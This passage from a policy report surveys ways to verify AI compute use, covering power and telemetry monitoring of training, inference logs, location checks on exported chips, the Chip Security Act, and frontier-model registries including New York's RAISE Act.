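The regulator can improve these odds by requiring a higher probability from the forest before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. It can also require two alarms in a row. This would leave about nine false alarms and 98 correct ones if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because an ordinary program that resembles training for half a minute is likely to do so for the next half-minute too.

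Customer size is a better filter. If the provider first used its billing records to rule out every customer too small for a frontier training run, the classifier would only have to check a short list.

Even without a filter, 402 enquiries are far fewer than 10,000, and they would uncover 99 of the 100 runs. So the false alarms are tolerable if each one leads only to a question that the customer can answer quickly, but not if the provider automatically cuts the customer off.

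### Measuring current from outside the chip

The chip's built-in readings pass through software that its operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge them or replay old ones. This is a serious problem when a company trains on its own chips, but less of one in a rented data centre, where the provider takes the readings and the customer has no control over them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore used a sensor that an inspector could own, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200.

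The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on language models not in its training data. The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did nearly as well with 1/256 as many, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

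Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that, unlike these classifiers, doesn't need examples of chips training models. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does only that work. A statistical model fitted to these recordings then scores how unusual each new stretch of current is, and several unusual stretches close together raise an alarm.

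Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. On the test day, the chip also ran 188 hidden episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but with so little data the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many at scale, since 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

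An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. The monitor would suit an agreement under which operators must declare everything that certain chips do. A company that serves one model from a dedicated cluster could probably comply. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would have far more kinds of work to declare and record, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

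The baseline recordings have to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so any inspector would have noticed the mistake. Another version used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the model of normal work. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

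Training during the baseline recording can blind the monitor in the same way, so an inspector needs to witness the recording. The inspector should also test the monitor from time to time with known training work. The working monitor flagged all of this work, while the blinded one flagged 0.17%. The baseline also needs more than one recording session. In a smaller check, monitors with baselines recorded on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days.

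### One meter for a whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a lot of work. Kimpson and colleagues instead propose metering the building's power supply and looking for the once-a-second rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they track it with a method astronomers use to search for faint gravitational waves. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

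In simulated data-centre power readings, this method detected at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, each meter would still produce about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore also tried combining the evidence from a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

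A power meter detects training by its regular rhythm, but other work can have a regular rhythm too. A data centre that processes a large batch of documents in step might appear to be training a model. A power meter also doesn't give a good measure of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that total power draw alone only weakly limits the possible amount of undeclared compute, although the limit tightens if an inspector can re-run the declared work.

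### Testing machines whose software cannot be trusted

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) considers a harder case, in which the operator may have altered both the computer and the GPU and the inspector has no sensor of their own. It proposes that the inspector give the chip a task and time the answer. Each task includes a fresh random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The tasks also run much better on a GPU than on other hardware, which makes it hard to pass them to a different machine. A chip that is busy with other work will return the answer late.

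Some of the tasks take up the chip's processing power, such as solving a search puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining or multiplying very large matrices. In a separate test, the inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and asks at unpredictable moments for a result that depends on it. If the data has moved to the computer's ordinary memory, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip, the model pushed out part of the data and the delay was easy to see.

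These tests show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. The language models in the experiments were running inference, so there is no evidence yet that timing can distinguish inference from training. The method seems better suited to simpler questions, such as whether chips that a company has declared idle are idle.

The processing tasks also use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses little power, but it occupies three-quarters of an 80 GB H100's memory, which the owner then can't use for anything else. The researchers leave measuring false-positive and false-negative rates to future work, so a regulator could not yet estimate how many alarms would be correct.

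### From the laboratory to the data centre

The experiments are all much smaller than a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips.

| Experiment | Source of the readings | Largest test | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors in the chip | Machines with up to eight GPUs | Training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables | One H200 | Training |
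| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cables | One H200, running a model with 168 million parameters | Undeclared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's power supply | Simulated data centre | A rhythm like that of training |
| Monfared and colleagues | Timed tasks | T4 and H100 GPUs | A busy chip or displaced data |

Larger scale could make detection easier in some respects. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs easier to recognise than training on one, because the chips also exchange data in a distinctive way. But in a real data centre, the many jobs running at once, the cooling equipment and the power supplies may blur the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation because measurements from whole facilities are commercial secrets, and they are still planning their test on real hardware.

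Ansari cites an older result obtained under conditions closer to normal use. Classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data such as records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster, whose users had no reason to hide what they were doing. Publicly funded clusters that train open models could supply more such records, since less of their work is secret.

Built-in readings also need protection from tampering before a regulator can rely on them for a company's own chips. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring program must get its readings by a route the operator can't alter. The chip must sign them with a key held in its hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from resending old readings. And the program must be able to prove that nobody has modified it.

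None of this is in place today. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure areas of processors where one might be kept. An external probe avoids the problem of forged readings, but the inspector needs physical access to the building and a way to stop the operator from interfering with the probe. A government could require that access from companies on its own territory, but rival states would need an agreement, which does not yet exist.

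For now, logging GPU activity is probably most practical in rented data centres, where the provider already controls the chips and can take readings at almost no cost. The provider could log which customers appear to be training models and compare this with what those customers have declared, although the log would depend on the provider's honesty.

### Usage logs for inference

A perfect training log would still miss inference, which Epoch AI estimates used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU's compute threshold and the revoked US threshold count only training and place no duty on inference.

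Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Running a model will therefore have used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 45 days.

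Using more compute at inference can also replace some training. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, an ability might take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but only 10^24 if it uses much more compute on each answer. A model like the second one would fall below both legal thresholds, and a classifier designed to detect training would treat its heavy use as harmless.

The records needed to track inference mostly exist. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all record the number of input and output tokens for each request. They also count reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards its answer, and record when a request saves computing by reusing text the system has already processed. The companies bill by these counts, so they have good reason not to undercount, and customers have reason to complain about overcounting. These incentives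 give some protection against misreporting, which is missing when a developer reports its own training compute.

To convert token counts into FLOP, a regulator would also need to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, which companies often keep secret. Old requests may also be hard to investigate. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of content storage, while Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who learned of a harmful use six months after it happened might find only billing totals.

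Usage logs also miss some activity. A company that runs its own model for its own research has no customer to bill, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it on private hardware without any provider recording it. Ansari rates per-request accounting as ready to deploy, but that rating doesn't cover how well the technology resists cheating. None of the 20 inference controls in the study, including this one, would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

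Privacy is a bigger obstacle for logs of requests to a model than for training logs, because someone's requests can reveal a lot about them. A regulator that only wanted to know how much compute a model uses could ask for monthly totals, which would reveal almost nothing about individuals. But it would need the individual records to trace a particular misuse to a customer.

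## Checking where exported AI chips are

Inspectors can examine a chip only if they know where it is. When a US company sells AI chips abroad, the main record of who has them is the exporter's paperwork, which lists a buyer and a destination. The chips may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and nobody has to update the paperwork at each step. This gap matters most for China, because the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Researchers and legislators have proposed keeping an official list of chip owners and adding a way to verify each chip's approximate location.

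### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If each chip had the computing power of an H100, together they would provide about 3% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026.

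The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, explained in an interview that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models based on those cases, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

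There is better evidence about how chips are smuggled. A researcher explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia often imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also maps the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

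Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). So the dispute is now mostly about what to do about smuggling.

### A registry of chip owners

Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry in which chip makers and resellers report every transfer. The maker would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. At each later sale, the seller would report the new owner and location, and the new owner would confirm them. Until then, the seller would still have to account for the chip. If a shell company sold its stock and vanished, the registry would list the serial numbers of the chips with no confirmed owner, and officials could refuse to let the company's suppliers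 export more.

Inspectors would then compare the list with the chips. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips and secretly resold 500. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is gone. The inspector should read each serial number electronically from the chip, because smugglers change labels. The visit must also come at short notice, or the company could borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

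Checking where exported chips are is difficult because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to investigate, has too few staff. It also has a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). Avellar suggests on-site inspections only for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, Avellar notes, but a company could stage one or generate the footage with AI. Most of the interest is therefore in checks that a computer can run remotely.

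### Measuring distance by delay

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but the satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It relies on "landmark" servers, trusted computers at known locations, and on a secret key stored in the chip. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark server near the chip's declared location sends it a fresh random number.
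2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh number rules out a prepared reply.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. The server repeats the check and keeps the fastest reply, since ordinary network traffic can slow any single message.
5. The regulator converts that time into a maximum distance and compares it with the declared location.

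Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If the signal travels over fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A smuggler could shorten that time by using radio, which travels at about 300 km per millisecond. A regulator could allow for this by using the higher speed in the calculation, which raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km and still excludes China.

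The calculation gives an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables rarely run straight and every device along the way adds a delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that limit. For the same reason, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A smuggler can easily delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has moved.

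Several servers in different places can narrow down the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fibre speed, a signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay makes the estimate less accurate. Near a border, the servers have to be close to the chips. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border.

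### What a location check can miss

A correct location doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A chip can be in Malaysia, where the exporter said it would be, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department's November rule addresses remote access separately. The location check also can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, so it could miss a chip that moved to a different owner across town.

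A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar points out that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and according to Transformer, investigations have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. The regulator would therefore rarely detect a diversion as it happened. It could recognise a chip's failure to respond as suspicious only if it knew when and where the chip should have come online. This is a good reason to combine the check with a central chip registry, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests.

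Many chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as repairs, storage or being in a data centre kept offline for security. If the registry listed a million exported chips and 1% of them failed to respond in a given month, officials would have 10,000 cases to investigate. They could limit their first checks to large groups of unresponsive chips sold to the same buyer.

A more serious weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then load the key onto a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer every check on time while the chip was used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its own hardware "fingerprint" instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Until something like it works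 at scale, the check is probably most useful against smugglers who lack the skill to extract keys or find it too expensive to do so for thousands of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a matching bill. The bills would require companies that export advanced AI chips to be able to verify where the chips are. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

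The bill as introduced gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Exporters would have had to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also have let Commerce build a registry of chip owners, though it did not require one. Commerce could have recorded each exported chip's location and current user, and required exporters to supply that information.

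The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill gives the Commerce Department a year to act and requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism can be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies and signals from the chips.

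These options differ greatly in strength. A delay-based check gives evidence that the owner can't easily fake, while a company's statement about its own chips is little better than the original export paperwork. So the law's effect would depend on which options Commerce accepted. Supporters of the bill emphasise that companies can choose, but Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the committee's version as leaving the decision to Commerce. Rehman also objects that the bill's audits would be "periodic" rather than random, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

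Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He agreed on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Bloomberg reported that the text contains the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the House Rules Committee was due to take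 up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The requirement would do little about the chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new tracking software.

### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Foster says its representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing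 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Nvidia's own products have since weakened the objection that checking chips' locations is not feasible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

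This shows that Nvidia can collect location data on a large scale from customers who cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence about customers who want to cheat. Customers run the tool themselves and use it to verify their chips for government audits. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. The tool relies on signed reports, which according to Voltgrid News work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. But researchers have demonstrated a delay-based check on the older H100, so the lack of support for older chips may be partly Nvidia's choice. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

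Other critics worry about the effect on security and trade. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that the bill was not a viable solution and risked doing more harm than good. In 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected backdoors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, and feared that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips. That fear had some basis, as China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in late July 2025 about claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). If other governments come to share the suspicion, their companies might buy from Huawei instead.

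Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes is weaker and only bars interpreting the bill as *requiring* them. Still, a delay-based check doesn't need a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, so the landmark server learns nothing about the data the chip is processing. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because buyers may distrust tracked chips no matter how the check works. They have few alternatives of the same quality now, but that could change while such a law is in force.

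### CSET's assessment

The most thorough assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and electronic methods such as GPS and delay-based checks. They judged each method on whether its result can be verified, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering and how easily officials can repeat it. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. All the others failed on resistance to tampering, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

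The researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and delay-based checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. Simulation results depend on assumptions, but this one held across so many of them that it is fairly strong evidence for using delay-based checks routinely. CSET would use physical inspections mainly to follow up on leads.

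CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate that the system could need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Rented servers might cost less, and the H100 demonstration used Google's. Even $12.5 million is under 3% of the $450 million that the administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027. Paying people to investigate the alerts may cost more than the system itself.

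The study also recommends that a single body keep records of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, so that no chip's record is lost when a reseller goes out of business. That body could be the Bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A separate organisation certified by the Bureau would run the landmark servers, because a company checking its own customers has a conflict of interest. Fleet Intelligence has no such separation, because Nvidia supplies the tool and Nvidia's customers operate it.

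CSET supports location verification with reservations. It expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds that their shortcomings limit their value and have received too little attention. It advises letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department requires any one of them. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

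Even with a reliable alert, US officials can't inspect or seize a chip once it is in China, so any penalty has to fall on the exporter, the reseller or the next shipment. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, verified before they could connect. That would give the government a way to act on the chip itself, but it would also come close to the kill switch that supporters of the current bill say they oppose.

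## A registry of frontier models: the 2024 proposal and New York's registration duty

A government needs a registry of models to know which models companies have trained, because a record of where chips are doesn't include that information. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design for one. New York will require large developers to register from 1 January 2027, but its registry will list companies instead of models and omit most of the information the 2024 design would have collected.

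### Which models would qualify

Under the proposal, a developer would have to register any model that met at least one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 (100 trillion) tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 (one trillion) parameters active when the model runs
- at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, plus either training mainly on data from a high-risk field or a demonstrated ability to make that field easier to enter

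The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the ability of an AI to copy and improve itself.

The first three conditions overlap, because training compute depends on the numbers of parameters and tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. But each condition covers some models that the others don't. A model with 70 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens uses only 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to register because of its data and not its compute. Developers have a good reason to build such models, because small models cost less to run.

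McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, is below all three general thresholds. The fourth condition could cover far more models than they intended. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, so even a fairly small general-purpose model would have to register if someone showed that it helped beginners carry out cyberattacks.

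Like other compute thresholds, these would quickly become outdated. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose to keep revising the thresholds and to replace them with tests of what models can do once those tests are reliable enough.

### Before release, then twice a year

A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. Earlier registration would give officials more time, but the developer wouldn't yet know the final compute or test results, and many experimental models never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control during testing. Under their rule, a company could use a very capable model internally for a year without registering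 it. The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal would have covered that model before its training began.

Developers release many versions of the same model, and at least fifty models have been called GPT-3. The proposal would let developers group similar versions into a "family", much as US drug regulators accept one application for several strengths of the same medicine. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. Four successive releases, each 19% larger than the last, would double the model's size without triggering a full entry.

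The regular update might catch that, because developers would have to confirm or correct their entries every six months, whether or not they had released anything. McKernon and colleagues thought Commerce's quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers, while annual updates would leave the registry out of date.

### What an entry would contain

Each entry would begin with the developer's legal name, address and emergency contacts, followed by the model's name, version, release date and current status. The developer would explain in a few plain sentences what the model does and what else people might use it for. It would also say whether outsiders can download the parameters, training data or code, which matters because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

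The entry would then give the model's total and active parameters, its training compute (including later stages such as fine-tuning) and the number of training tokens. The total parameter count and the compute figure would have to be accurate to within 10%, and the token count to within 5%. The 10% margin for compute is much stricter than the European Commission's 30%. The proposal measures the compute figure against an independent assessment, which would be difficult to make. An assessor would need the developer's own logs, because chip-hours alone don't give a figure that precise.

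Developers would describe their training data by selecting types from a list, such as text, labelled pictures of people, voice recordings or genetic data. The paper's summary also mentions the data's provenance, but the detailed recommendations leave out sources and copyright status for now because developers would resist disclosing them.

The description of the architecture would cover the general type of model, the number and kinds of layers, and any external memory. It should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not to copy it. McKernon and colleagues admit that officials would find these descriptions hard to verify and that developers might keep them vague.

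In the hardware field, the developer would report the total speed of the clusters used, but not their locations, because those could help a saboteur. The developer would also say whether it runs the model on its own hardware or in the cloud, and name any cloud provider. The provider's name may be the most useful item here, because a regulator would then know whom to ask for the chip-hours, which would connect the registry to a compute log.

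Developers would also describe how they protect the parameters, data and code, ideally using a standard scale such as the security levels published by the research organisation RAND. In a separate field, they would list the safety indicators they watch after release, the levels that trigger a response and the planned response.

### How self-reported test results can mislead

Under the proposal, developers would report the methods and results of the tests they had chosen to run, as under Executive Order 14110. They would not have to run any particular test, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have nothing to report on the subject.

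Even accurately reported test scores can mislead. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Luck alone will typically move its score by about three percentage points from one run to the next. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best run, the registered score will average about 75%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer a low score, and reporting the worst of ten runs would give about 65%. A developer could also get a low score by testing the model without the tools or careful instructions that a determined user would supply. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

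McKernon and colleagues would ask for question-by-question results where possible, which would help a reviewer spot some of these problems. The registry should also record how many times the developer ran each test. But they accept that current tests can't prove a model safe, and they warn of "safety-washing", in which the public trusts a model because it passed tests that weren't sensitive enough to find the danger.

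### Fines and the duty to use registered models

The first enforcement tool is a fine on developers who file false information or fail to register. A fixed fine is hard to set because developers range from small academic teams to huge companies, so McKernon and colleagues prefer a percentage of annual turnover or a daily charge. They cite EU data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

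The 2024 proposal's main tool is a duty on the developer's customers to check that any model they use that meets the thresholds is registered. They could be fined for using one that wasn't. The duty would start six to twelve months after the registry opened, and officials would list each registered model in a public database under a unique identifier. Similar rules already require banks to verify their customers and American pharmacies to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner.

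To enforce this duty, an official would need to show only that a model met a threshold, was not on the registry and was in use at the business. The official would not have to prove that the model had hurt anyone or that its developer had been careless. Proving either is slow and difficult when a model has many users and its workings are obscure. The developer of an unregistered model would also lose sales even if no official acted, because phone makers and search engine companies would be unwilling to risk a fine. McKernon and colleagues don't expect governments to prosecute individual chatbot users, and think the duty would work best between businesses.

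The main problem is that a buyer who couldn't find a model in the database wouldn't know whether it was illegally unregistered or too small to qualify, because the figures that would settle the question would be confidential. According to the paper, developers would reassure their large customers through contractual guarantees. That would help, but customers would be relying on the developer's word. The duty also does nothing about false entries, since a model registered with invented figures would still appear in the database.

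### Registration without a licence

Licensing lets officials stop an activity before it starts. McKernon and colleagues reject it for now because nobody knows which standards a frontier model should meet. They argue that strict rules now would delay useful products and provoke opposition from developers, and that officials would not understand what the rules would achieve. A registry would help officials learn enough to write better rules, including licensing rules if those proved sensible.

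This order is reasonable, but registration could still become a form of licensing. If businesses may use only registered models, an official who can reject an entry can keep a model off the market. To prevent this, the government would have to accept every complete entry, however alarming its contents. The paper also suggests that developers could display a logo or "stamp of approval", which customers could easily mistake for a safety mark even though registration would involve no approval.

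Developers may also doubt that the registry would stay modest. The paper denies that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but it lists licensing, audits, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off switches among the measures a registry could later make possible.

McKernon and colleagues say the burden would be small, but they don't estimate it in hours or money. They are probably right about the burden on developers. Quarterly reports to Commerce would have taken each company little time, and developers would update this registry half as often. Developers also already have most of the information. Detailed test results and a security assessment would take more work, but not much for a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP of compute.

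Much of the burden would fall on the businesses that use frontier models and on the government. Each business would have to check a model's registration status and might want to keep proof. The government would need staff who could understand an architecture description and judge a security plan. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that verifying security would take a team of specialists or outside contractors, and they want the government to do most of the work itself so that it builds expertise. If the government doesn't hire enough people, the registry will be cheap to run, but nobody will check the entries.

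### Confidential or public entries

The public could look up whether a model was registered, but only approved officials could see the rest of the registry. McKernon and colleagues give good reasons for this confidentiality. Rivals could learn from details of a model's design, criminals could learn from tests of its dangerous abilities, and companies would object less to a private registry.

They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny. That is a disadvantage for accountability, because a government office would be the only forum, in Bovens's terms, able to question the developers. If the office was short of staff or reluctant to act, no journalist or outside researcher could notice a suspicious entry.

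A model registry could publish basic facts while keeping sensitive data private, as the US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's chemicals registry do for products. It could publish each model's release date, the thresholds it crossed and the kinds of tests it had undergone. Rivals would learn very little from the fact that a model used more than 10^26 FLOP, but publishing it would help buyers and researchers notice which models were missing from the registry.

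### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that the bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

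The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore qualify even if no single stage passes the threshold, a case that Commerce's 2024 proposal left unclear. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

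To register, a company must file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts. Under the text on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own 50% or more, and many have no owner that large. A cloud provider with a 10% stake in a developer would therefore appear in the statement only if the developer was private.

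Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of running the scheme.

The statement does not have to list any models. The office can ask for more information, so it could add a list of models later, but otherwise a company with ten frontier models can file the same statement as a company with one. The law also does not require companies to report training compute, even though compute determines which companies it covers. A company that put its largest model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations would not have to register, and outside estimates are usually too imprecise to show that the figure was wrong.

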